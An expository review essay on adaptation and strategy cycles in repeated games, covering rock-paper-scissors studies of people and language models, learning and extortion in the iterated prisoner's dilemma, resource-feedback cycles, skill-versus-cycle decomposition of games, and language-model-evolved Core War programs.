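When everyone in a group is adapting, it is hard to tell how well one person has read the others. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024) used programmed opponents instead. Across the experiments, 411 people played games of 300 rounds against 15 kinds of bot. Seven of these bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beat the person's previous action. The other eight counted patterns in the person's choices, predicted the next choice and played the action that would beat it.

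Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four language models play the same bots, 20 games against each. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, in late 2025. A player choosing at random would win a third of the rounds against any bot, while someone who knew a fixed bot's rule could win about 90%.

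| opponent | win rate of people and GPT OSS 120B | win rate of both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| simpler fixed-rule bots | well above a third | higher than people's |
| two more complex fixed-rule bots | about a third | clearly above a third |
| most complex fixed-rule bot | about a third | about a third |
| two hardest counting bots | below a third | slightly above a third |

*Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* similarly reports that people readily exploit simple transitions, such as an opponent who always plays rock after paper, but struggle with more complex sequences. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 also approached the best possible win rate against the fixed-rule bots sooner than people did, although people eventually reached a similar level. GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on, perhaps because it could not make good use of a long history.

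The comparison favours the language models. Before every choice, they received a written record of all previous rounds, whereas people saw each round's result and had to remember the earlier ones. The prompt also asked the models to consider the opponent's strategy. The models' higher win rates may therefore be partly due to having the full record.

### What the fitted programs contain

To describe how each kind of player chose, Caroline Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Programs scored higher the better they predicted players' choices and the simpler they were. For people and for each language model, the researchers then examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

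Every program estimated how valuable each action was and kept a record of the opponent's past actions. The opponent records differed in detail:

| players | what the program records about the opponent | entries |
|---|---|---|
| people and GPT OSS 120B | how often each action occurs | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | how often each action follows each previous action | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | how often each action follows each pair of previous actions | 27 |

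Suppose a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order. Each action occurs a third of the time, so the three-entry record doesn't help predict the next one. The nine-entry record does, because it shows that paper follows rock. This fits the finding that the stronger models won more often. However, the programs describe patterns in the choices and may not match the process that produced them.

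People and the stronger models differ less than the opponent records alone suggest. The human program also stores a value for each action after every combination of the two players' previous actions, which makes 27 values. It can therefore learn which reply works after rock without explicitly predicting paper. The same table can represent a win-lose-tie rule, because the two previous actions determine who won. The programs for the stronger models have tables of the same size, but they learn more from each round than the human program does because they also update the values of actions the player did not choose.

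A single program for everyone also hides differences between people, and some people may have tracked opponents in more detail. None of the programs, for people or language models, accounted for an opponent that was tracking the player in return. That may explain why even the strongest models gained little against the hardest counting bots.

Language models had already improved considerably at this game. Caroline Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in ten-round games. GPT-4 could track opponents in a basic way but still did worse than people.

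### When a winning strategy becomes predictable

Using a successful strategy against a counting bot can remove the strategy's advantage. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, examined one of Brockbank and Vul's bots in which this is easy to see. The bot counts how often a player repeats their last action, moves "up" to the action that beats it, or moves "down" to the action that it beats. It predicts that the player will make the most common of these moves again and plays the action that would beat the predicted one.

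Suppose a player has repeated 30 times, moved up 34 times and moved down 35 times. The bot expects another move down, and moving up beats its reply:

| next use of "up" | count for "up" beforehand | count for "down" | chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 34 | 35 | 100% |
| second | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| third | 36 | 35 | 0% |

After the second use, "up" has become the most common move, so the bot predicts it and beats it every time. Repeating the last action now wins. The three ways of moving form a rock-paper-scissors game of their own, in which the bot's record of past moves determines which one wins.

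Lyu and Xu took the counts after round 100 in 21 recorded human matches and simulated a computer procedure taking over from there. The procedure tried the three strategies, then recommended one or none for the next round. It found a strategy with at least a 55% chance of winning that round in 8.8% of replays when it had up to 80 more rounds, but in only 1.6% when it had up to 200. With the higher limit, it tested the first strategy for 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn that strategy. The decline follows from the bot's counting rule, and the replays contain no new human choices, but they show why a long record of success can be a poor predictor of the next round.

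Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against bots with three depths of reasoning. The simplest bot did not reason about the player, while the most sophisticated took account of the player's beliefs about it. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. For each extra level of reasoning, people's average score per round fell by about 0.03 and a DeepSeek model's fell by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06. GPT-5 received only the last ten rounds of history but still scored higher than the other groups at every level.

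A second game in the same study shows more directly what happens to a player who keeps making the same choice. Players acted as an employee who chose to work or shirk, while a bot employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking scores more when the employer does not inspect, but this bot tracked the employee's choices. DeepSeek shirked in about 99% of rounds and earned an average of 18 points per round, compared with about 27 for people, who shirked in 66%. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% and earned 18.5. Across the human group and seven language-model groups, those that switched more often tended to earn more, but the groups also differed in how well they predicted the employer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of switching.

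### What players learned and what they brought

Some habits must have come from outside the experiments. Caroline Wang and colleagues cite studies in which people favour rock in the first round, before they have seen any results. Language models have similar biases towards familiar labels, so Sohail and colleagues renamed the three actions J, Q and Z.

The origin of the win-lose-tie rule is less clear. Cycling already appeared in the first 150 rounds of the Zhejiang experiment, so the students either arrived with much of the rule or learned it quickly. Payoffs also affected their behaviour. Players were especially likely to repeat an action when a win paid only 1.1 points. Researchers would need to compare response probabilities in the first few rounds with those in later rounds to tell an existing habit from early learning.

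People won more often against the simpler bots as the game went on, which is clear evidence that they learned while playing. However, most people played only one bot, so the results do not show whether they learned anything that would help against a different one.

The division between knowledge of a particular bot and the general ability to find patterns is sharper in language models than in people. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them on the game, so their weights stayed the same. Any improvement was in-context adaptation, a change in behaviour within one episode that comes from what the model has observed. Deleting the record of earlier rounds would remove everything the model had learned about that bot, but not its ability to find patterns, which came from earlier training.

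Changing the prompt could also alter behaviour that looked fixed. When Sohail and colleagues asked DeepSeek to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it shirked in 60% of rounds instead of 99%, and its average payoff rose from 18 to 25. In rock-paper-scissors, the same request halved the rate at which its score fell against deeper reasoners but did not significantly change its overall score.

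## What do learners acquire when cooperation is the trait rewarded and then punished?

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, both players can do well or both can do badly. Each player either cooperates, which lowers their own payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b, or defects, which changes neither payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

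In a single meeting, defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the same two players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before, so cooperating can raise a player's payoff against one co-player and lower it against the next.

### Where the reward changes sign

A player with a reactive strategy cooperates with probability p if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the co-player defected. Always cooperating is (p, q) = (1, 1), always defecting is (0, 0), and tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 0). The difference r = p − q, the player's reciprocity, measures how much its behaviour depends on what the co-player does.

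Suppose that you cooperate in a share x of the rounds of a very long game against a co-player with a reactive strategy. The co-player cooperates with probability p after those rounds and q after the others, so:

co-player's rate of cooperation = px + q(1 − x) = q + rx

your average payoff = b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x

Each extra act of cooperation lowers a learner's payoff by c and raises it by br, where r is the co-player's reciprocity. More cooperation therefore increases the payoff if r is above c/b and reduces it if r is below. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is one third.

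| co-player's p | co-player's q | reciprocity | always cooperating earns | always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |

The co-player in the second row is at least as cooperative as the one in the first, whatever you do, yet cooperating with it is a mistake. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the co-player responds to it, however cooperative that co-player is.

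If a player treats everyone alike, the same threshold applies to the population's average reciprocity instead of r. In a mixture of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, such a player does better by cooperating when more than a third of the others play tit-for-tat. The reward for cooperation therefore depends on the frequency of reciprocators. A population of unconditional cooperators penalises cooperation as much as a population of unconditional defectors does, because reciprocity is zero in both.

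### Learners that follow the reward

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 learners that started with random values of p and q. At each step, every learner played all the others, then shifted its p and q in the direction that would most quickly raise its own average payoff, without anticipating how the others would change. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, so the sign changed at a reciprocity of one half, and only about one learner in eight started above that.

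When every learner had the same learning rate, which sets how much it shifts its strategy, the whole population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied widely around the same average, the population ended up close to a form of generous tit-for-tat that always returns cooperation and forgives half of defections. Payoffs were then almost as high as possible.

The difference arises early. Average reciprocity starts at about zero, so cooperating lowers a learner's payoff, and all the learners reduce both p and q. Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, while slow learners have barely changed, so the slow learners then mostly meet defectors. Their p applies only after a co-player has cooperated, which now seldom happens, so it has little effect on their payoff and barely changes. Their q applies after every defection and falls quickly. If their co-players were all pure defectors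 that cooperated by mistake once in a thousand rounds, q would fall 999 times as fast as p.

When cooperation is at its lowest, the slow learners have therefore lost their forgiveness but still have a high p, which makes them close to tit-for-tat. If there are enough of them, average reciprocity is high enough for cooperation to be rewarded again, and even the learners that had become defectors start moving back towards cooperation. If all learners learn at the same rate, their p falls together at the start, and too little reciprocity survives for cooperation to recover.

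Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by swapping the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when all its members were given the same low rate, and the population that had learned at a single rate still ended in defection when its members were given varied rates. By then, the outcome depended mainly on how much reciprocity the learners had kept.

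As the recovering population becomes more forgiving, its reciprocity falls from nearly 1 towards one half, where cooperation neither benefits nor harms the cooperator. Learning stops there for the same reason that Hawk-Dove settles at an even split. In the simulation, some learners became too forgiving before reaching that point, others began to exploit them, and the population became less forgiving in response. These swings gradually died down.

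Generous tit-for-tat is a fragile endpoint because it removes the advantage of defecting without making defection worse than cooperation. A disturbance that lowers reciprocity slightly gives defection the advantage again. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population with equal learning rates cannot recover from such a disturbance. They also disturbed each kind of population in 500 simulations. Every learner returned to a high p when learning rates varied, but none did when the rates were equal.

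Like varied learning rates, small random errors in the updates can rescue cooperation. They took a population with equal rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, although two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting. At some ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation in learning rates was enough to rescue cooperation.

Each successful learner ends up with a conditional rule. If its learning stopped, it would always cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, though defecting would earn it more reward, and would cooperate with an unconditional defector in half of all rounds. If its learning continued, it would stop cooperating with either.

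### From defection to cooperation and back

Selection and imitation often produce a cycle in place of a settled rule. Suppose that players make rare mistakes in an endless game with b = 3 and c = 1. Rounded to whole numbers, the average payoffs per round are:

| | against always defect | against tit-for-tat | against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| always defect earns | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| tit-for-tat earns | 0 | 1 | 2 |
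| always cooperate earns | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat players earn only 1 against each other because, after a single mistaken defection, each keeps answering the other's last defection with another. Over a long game, they defect on half their moves.

In a population of defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player does slightly worse than the defectors because it sometimes cooperates in return when one of them cooperates by mistake. But tit-for-tat players earn 1 when they meet one another, so a few are enough to give the strategy an advantage. Once tit-for-tat has taken over, an unconditional cooperator earns 2 against it and spreads, because it never answers defection with defection. Once cooperators are common, a defector earns 3 while they earn 2.

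The first step away from defection is the hardest. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* puts the chance that a single tit-for-tat mutant takes over a population of 100 defectors at 1.3%, barely above the 1% for a mutant with no advantage.

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated imitation among players with many different reactive strategies. Wolfe and Plotkin recount that most populations ended in defection, but that tit-for-tat occasionally helped establish generous tit-for-tat, which resisted defectors. Sigmund warned Discover magazine against thinking that generous cooperation was "the usual thing". When Lorens Imhof and Nowak later added continual mutation, populations kept moving between cooperation and defection.

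Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found the full cycle in finite populations with mutation, using just the three strategies in the table. Always defecting was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who switched from it alone would do worse. Even so, the population kept leaving it, and under some conditions the time average of the cycle was entirely tit-for-tat.

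The average is more informative here than in rock-paper-scissors, where players may never hold the mixture that their play averages to. An average concentrated on tit-for-tat means that nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat nearly all the time. An observer who sampled the population at a random moment would very probably find reciprocators, and could easily assume that they would always dominate.

### Why no strategy is safe

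The cycle does not require mistakes. Suppose players never make mistakes and each round is followed by another with probability 3/4, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, and two tit-for-tat players earn a total of 8. A defector earns 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards, so it cannot invade.

An unconditional cooperator, however, behaves like a tit-for-tat player as long as nobody defects. The two then earn the same, so selection favours neither, and chance can make unconditional cooperators common. A defector earns 12 from each unconditional cooperator. Once they make up more than 5/9 of the population, a defector earns more than 8 on average and spreads.

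García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because a mutant that does equally well lets in another that could not have invaded alone. Defection can be invaded in the same way. Among defectors, a player that defects first and then copies its co-player does as well as the others. If such players drift to more than about 26% of the population, a newcomer that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies does better than everyone else. It loses 1 against them in the first round, but they then copy its cooperation.

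García and van Veelen report from their earlier work that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that is likely enough to continue, every Nash equilibrium has such a path out of it. More sophisticated strategies can also be displaced this way. In their simulations, strategies could grow to any length, and mutations could add, remove or rewire their parts. Populations that started with only defectors still moved back and forth between defection and cooperation.

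Their result is relevant to whether a conditional rule can last. Tit-for-tat includes a response to defectors, but in a fully cooperative population that response is never used. A player that has lost it behaves the same way and earns the same payoff, so selection does not preserve it. The population gradually loses the response that protected cooperation, even though its members still cooperate.

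Occasional mistakes keep the response in use, but they also lower the payoffs of players who use it, as in feuds between tit-for-tat players. Another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, which helps it recover from mistakes. García and van Veelen note that it outperforms tit-for-tat when players sometimes make mistakes, but defectors can still invade it.

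How long each phase lasts depends on which new strategies appear. García and van Veelen argue that this matters more than how clever the players are. Many models assume that any strategy can mutate into any other with equal probability. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) replaced that assumption with other plausible patterns of mutation and found less cooperation.

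Wolfe and Plotkin's learners avoided this cycle, but under different conditions. They adjusted their own strategies gradually instead of copying others, no new strategies arose by mutation, and built-in mistakes kept every response in use. They were also limited to reactive strategies, which rules out many of the routes that García and van Veelen describe. The simulations therefore show that reciprocity can last among selfish learners, but not that it would survive in a richer game.

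### When behaviour changes the resource

So far, the payoffs for each pair of moves have stayed the same. Cooperation can also gain and lose value because players deplete a shared resource. When fish are plentiful, for example, a crew that holds back gives up an easy catch. Once heavy fishing has depleted the stock, holding back may become the better choice, which lets the stock recover.

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added a resource level n to the replicator equation, running from 0 when the resource is depleted to 1 when it is full. Defection pays when the resource is full and cooperation pays when it is depleted. If x is the share of cooperators, one set of their payoffs gives:

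cooperator's advantage over a defector = (1 + x)(1 − 2n)

Whether cooperation or defection has the higher payoff depends only on the resource level, and switches when the resource is half full. Cooperators replenish the resource and defectors deplete it, so the population's past behaviour determines which strategy has the higher payoff now. With these symmetric payoffs, the population and the resource cycle forever around a loop determined by their starting values, as in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

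With other payoffs, the outcome depends on whether it pays more to be the first to change behaviour or to join a change that everyone else has made. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe the two changes as a gold rush, when players start to exploit a full resource, and an environmental movement, when they start to spare a depleted one. Two of Weitz and colleagues' examples differ as follows:

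| gain from changing behaviour | example that oscillates | example that settles |
|---|---|---|
| leading the gold rush | 0.5 | 3 |
| leading the environmental movement | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| joining the gold rush | 0.25 | 1 |
| joining the environmental movement | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| product of the two gains from leading | 0.125 | 2.85 |
| product of the two gains from joining | 0.375 | 1.5 |

When all four gains are positive, oscillations grow if the product of the gains from joining is greater than the product of the gains from leading. If it is smaller, the population settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors with a partly depleted resource. Large gains from joining make a change speed up as it spreads, so behaviour overshoots. Large gains from leading start the change earlier and slow it down later.

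Each spell near an extreme is longer than the one before, as in rock-paper-scissors when play spirals outward. A generation born during a long spell of plenty would see only defection rewarded, even though the incentives would later reverse.

In Weitz and colleagues' model, the resource never recovers in the long run if a lone cooperator does worse than the defectors around it when the resource is depleted. This holds even if cooperation would be advantageous once everyone cooperated, because nobody gains by being the first to cooperate.

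How fast the resource changes does not affect whether their model oscillates. Tilman and colleagues show that this speed does matter when the resource also regrows by itself, as fish stocks do, or decays by itself, as pollution does. Cycles then occur only if the resource changes slowly enough compared with behaviour, because a fast-changing resource reverses the incentive before behaviour can overshoot.

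They also found that the simplest model of a shared fishery never cycles. The profit from extra fishing depends on the stock but not directly on what other boats are doing, so a boat earns the same whether it leads a change or joins one. Cycles are more plausible between grasses and legumes. Legumes gradually add nitrogen to the soil, which helps the grasses that compete with them, and it is usually easier for an established plant to spread than for a newcomer to get started.

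Individuals in these models are fixed cooperators or defectors, and only the proportion of each changes. A player that could see the resource might do better with a conditional rule, such as "hold back when it is less than half full". But if everyone in the symmetric game followed that rule, the resource would stay close to half full, where neither action has an advantage. The rule would lose its value once enough players had it, as with the animals that tracked food between two patches.

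### Extorting a player that adapts

A player that adapts to its co-player is also open to manipulation. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies, which guarantee the player a fixed, larger share of whatever the two players gain. With b = 3 and c = 1, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. If the co-player cooperates in a share y of rounds:

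extortioner's payoff = 3y − (5/7)y = (16/7)y

co-player's payoff = 3 × (5/7)y − y = (8/7)y

The extortioner always gets twice as much as its co-player. Its reciprocity of 5/7 is well above one third, so the co-player still earns more by cooperating more. If the co-player adapts to raise its own payoff, it ends up cooperating every time and earns about 1.1 a round, while the extortioner gets about 2.3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. If the co-player did not adapt and always defected, both would get nothing.

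Two such extortioners also earn nothing from each other, because each waits for the other to cooperate. But each has a reciprocity above one third, so either would gain by starting to cooperate unprompted. Mutual extortion can therefore push learners towards cooperation.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to produce this effect with neural networks. Earlier work by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues had done so by training fast, simple learners alongside slower ones that took the others' learning into account. Weis and colleagues asked whether a single kind of network could fill both roles, adapting quickly within a game from the moves it had seen and slowly between games as training changed its weights.

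Each game lasted 100 rounds, and cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2. Half of a network's games were against another learning network. The other half were against simple players with fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The network could tell which kind of player it faced only from that player's moves.

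The researchers trained networks in two ways. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the network learned to predict the course of a game, simulated 15 rounds ahead and favoured the actions that led to higher rewards. Networks trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

Removing either of two ingredients led to mutual defection:

- **No need to identify the co-player.** In one version, the network received a fixed player's probabilities at the start of the game, or a marker if the co-player was another learner. It could then play one way against learners and another way against fixed players, without having to adapt during the game.
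- **No varied opponents.** In the other version, networks trained only against another learner, so they had little reason to develop a general ability to adapt.

For the prediction method, the second comparison also replaced the fixed players with random moves in the games the network studied before training. The standard method involved no such change and gave the same result, so the missing opponents are a likelier explanation than the change to those games.

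Weis and colleagues then reproduced the proposed causal chain one step at a time. A network trained only against fixed players learned to identify its co-player within a game and switch to a best response, which is called in-context adaptation. When the researchers froze this network and trained a new one against it, the new network learned to extort it, drawing it into cooperation while taking the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two extortionate networks against each other, and both became more cooperative, within games and over training.

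The last link was weaker under the standard method. Some pairs of networks moved towards cooperation but later returned to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The standard method's exploiter also earned about 1.25 a round, more than the other method's exploiter (0.9) or mutual cooperation (1). Its irregular play suggests that it had found specific weaknesses in the frozen network and was not simply extorting it.

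Variety saved cooperation here, as it did in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, where slow learners preserved reciprocity that the rest of the population had lost. The fixed players in this case never learned, but they made adapting worthwhile for the others.

### Cooperativeness or influence?

Two networks that cooperate with each other might simply be cooperative. They might be reciprocators, or they might have learned to influence whomever they meet and found that cooperation is the best they can get from an equal. All three would look the same in a match between them. To separate them, a researcher could freeze the weights and change the co-player:

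| co-player | a cooperative learner | a reciprocator | a learner that influences others for gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects once it has recognised the co-player |
| always defects | cooperates | mostly defects | defects once it has recognised the co-player |
| adapts during the game | cooperates | returns cooperation | draws out cooperation and tries to give less back |
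| replays moves recorded in another game | cooperates | responds as it would to a live player | defects once its own moves prove to have no effect |

The first row is especially useful because an unconditional cooperator gives a learner nothing extra for cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin's generous learners would keep cooperating with it if their learning stopped, while a network that had learned best responses would exploit it.

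The last two rows distinguish cooperation meant to influence others from reciprocity. A recording can contain the same moves as a live player, but the learner can't change them. A reciprocator would treat the two alike, whereas a learner that cooperates only to influence others should stop cooperating with the recording.

Weis and colleagues' results count against the idea that learners acquire a general tendency to cooperate. Partway through training in the mixed pool, networks began their games against other learners with extortionate play, then cooperated more. Against fixed players that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected. The networks seem to have learned to get the most out of each co-player. However, the researchers took these measurements before cooperation had fully developed, so by the end of training the networks could have kept the extortionate opening or settled into ordinary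 reciprocity.

Changing the payoffs would show how general the learned rule is. Consider a fixed co-player that cooperates with probability 0.6 after cooperation and 0.3 after defection. If a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, always defecting against this co-player earns 0.6 points a round and always cooperating earns 0.2. If cooperation gave 5 points, defecting would earn 1.5 and cooperating 2. A network that pursued reward in whatever game it met would start cooperating with this co-player after seeing the new payoffs. A network that had only learned which co-players were worth cooperating with under the old payoffs would keep defecting.

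## Do skills accumulate while strategies go round?

A player who goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock has gained nothing, because there is only one way to play rock. In a richer game, such as Go or a chase between predator and prey, a player might return to an old strategy and carry it out better than before. Telling whether this has happened requires separating the player's ability from the luck of meeting opponents that suit it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every such game splits into a skill part and a cyclic part.

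### Splitting a game in two

In the skill part, every competitor has a rating, and the payoff between two competitors is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, each competitor's payoffs average zero across the population, so its wins offset its losses.

A competitor's rating is its average payoff against the whole population, itself included. Suppose that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 1:

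| | against A | against B | against C | rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A earns | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 |
| B earns | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C earns | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1/3 |

If skill were all that mattered, A would beat B by 1/3, B would beat C by 1/3 and A would beat C by 2/3. Subtracting these figures from the real payoffs leaves the cyclic part:

A against B = 2 − 1/3 = 5/3

B against C = 2 − 1/3 = 5/3

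C against A = 1 + 2/3 = 5/3

The game is therefore a small difference in skill plus a game of rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 5/3.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on aligning language models, proves that there is only one way to make this split for a given population. The cyclic part must average zero for each competitor, so a competitor's average payoff must equal its rating minus the average rating. Any two sets of ratings that work can therefore differ only by a constant added to every rating, which leaves the gaps between competitors unchanged.

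A has the highest rating in the example but still loses to C, because its lead over C is 2/3 and the stake of the cycle is 5/3. A would beat both rivals only if that lead were larger than the stake. A competitor that keeps gaining skill can therefore escape from a ring, but until its lead is large enough, every strategy in the ring still has a use.

The split also explains when self-play, in which a learner trains against current or past copies of itself, leads to lasting improvement. In a game of pure skill, a gain against one opponent is an equal gain against all, so a learner that keeps beating its latest copy keeps getting stronger. If the game is purely cyclic, any gain against one opponent comes with losses against others, and the learner can cycle through strategies forever without improving overall.

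### Whose average?

A rating depends on how common each opponent is. The ratings of 1/3, 0 and −1/3 assume equal numbers of A, B and C. If half the population is C and a quarter each is A and B, A's rating falls to 0 and B's rises to 0.5, so B now appears the most skilful. At the game's Nash equilibrium (40% A, 20% B and 40% C), all three ratings are zero and the skill part vanishes. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this happens in any symmetric zero-sum game if each strategy is weighted by its equilibrium share.

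The gaps between ratings stay the same in every population only in a game of pure skill. A high rating is therefore good evidence of a general skill only if it stays high when the opponents change.

A real improvement can also leave a rating unchanged. In the disc game, where each competitor is a point in a plane, moving a competitor twice as far from the centre doubles the size of all its wins and losses. A rock player that moves outwards beats scissors by more and loses to paper by more, so its average against a balanced population remains zero. But a group with such versions of rock, paper and scissors can win by more against an opponent who always plays the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore suggest judging whole populations by the range of strategies they have mastered, since no individual in a purely cyclic game is better than the rest.

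### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles at that level. The shape is narrow at both ends because few strategies lose to everything and few are very strong. It is widest in the middle, where many strategies are about equally good and each has its own weaknesses. If this is right, a learner should cycle through strategies most when it is mediocre and less as it improves.

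Part of the case is a proof that very long cycles of strategies exist. In the proof, each player uses its opening moves to signal an identification number while both a win and a loss are still possible. Each player then looks up the other's number in a table, and the two play out the result it gives. If each player can signal n bits, there are about 2ⁿ such strategies, and the table can set any pattern of wins and losses among them, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Go allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

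Nobody trying to win would play like this, so these strategies belong somewhere in the middle of the top. The proof does not show that cycles become rarer above them, so Czarnecki and colleagues tested this in nine games: StarCraft II and eight board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each board game, they created about 1,000 computer players, some of them trying to lose, that searched ahead to different depths. They found the Nash equilibrium among these players, set aside the players it used as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest until none remained. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middle levels of skill.

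In simulations of learning with these players, a population started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, the population reached the strongest player in almost every experiment. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling, while in a game of pure skill a population of one was enough. This supports the idea that skill accumulates once a learner has to beat a wide enough range of styles at the same time.

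The evidence has clear limits. The samples came from a few kinds of search program, though tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently. The StarCraft players came from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which repeatedly produced new players to beat the old ones. Its earliest players therefore lost to nearly everyone, which helped create the narrow bottom of the shape. Czarnecki and colleagues say this result describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

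The narrow tip is also less surprising because both players can see the full state of the game in all eight board games. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy that at least breaks even against any opponent over two games, with each player moving first in one. The best strategies therefore only tie with one another. How quickly cycles become rarer among slightly weaker strategies is uncertain.

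In some other games, the clusters grow with skill. One is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides a fixed number of units among several fields and wins the fields where they have more units. The clusters grow because strong players have to keep their division unpredictable. Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards, showed a similar pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues regard such games as less relevant to the ones people play for fun, but Colonel Blotto is a common model of electoral competition. Where success depends on hiding one's intentions, better players may face more cycles.

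### Programs that evolve to beat their predecessors

Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows a more direct test of whether skill accumulates. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior tries to crash its opponents, for example by putting an instruction in their path that ends any process executing it. Some warriors bomb the memory with such instructions, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for an opponent before attacking. Because code and data share the same memory, warriors can also rewrite themselves and one another.

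In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify warriors. They first ran 1,000 steps of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors separately. The evolved warriors collectively beat or tied with 96.3% of these opponents, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so training against a fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

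In the main experiment, the set of opponents changed from round to round. Each of 96 runs started from a different human-written warrior. In the first round, evolution searched for a program that could beat it, and the best one became the champion. Each later round searched for a program that could survive in the same memory as previous champions and outlast them. New programs faced the latest K champions, with K ranging from one to as many as ten. Old champions never changed. Within a round, the search kept the best program in each of many categories, defined by how many processes a program started and how much memory it used. Without these categories, the search found weaker programs.

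To measure general skill, the researchers tested champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors that had not been opponents during evolution. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these warriors, at every history length. The researchers' example, one of the better champions, beat 80% of them and tied with another 4%.

Cycles depended much more on history length. The researchers counted sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. Across all runs, there were 77% fewer of these sets with K = 10 than with K = 1.

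Together, the two results indicate that skills accumulated in this game while strategies went round. With K = 1, a new program only had to beat its immediate predecessor, and the champions formed many cycles, yet they still became better against unfamiliar opponents. One likely reason is that every round began its search from all the previous champions, whatever the history length, so useful code could survive after the opponent that had made it useful was gone. A learner that had to overwrite its old strategy to acquire a new one would not have this advantage.

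Some of the general skill probably came from running many processes at once, because an opponent has to stop every process to win. The best programs did this on average, though Kumar and colleagues treat the averages as a rough guide because the programs had faced different opponents. Another champion combined copying itself with bombing, two strategies that human programmers often use separately.

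Independent runs also produced champions with increasingly similar abilities. The researchers represented each champion's behaviour by its scores against the human-written warriors, and its code by a numerical summary from a text-embedding model. Over the rounds, behaviour became more alike across runs, while code stayed about as different as before. The runs reached similar abilities through different programs, much as insects and mammals evolved eyes separately.

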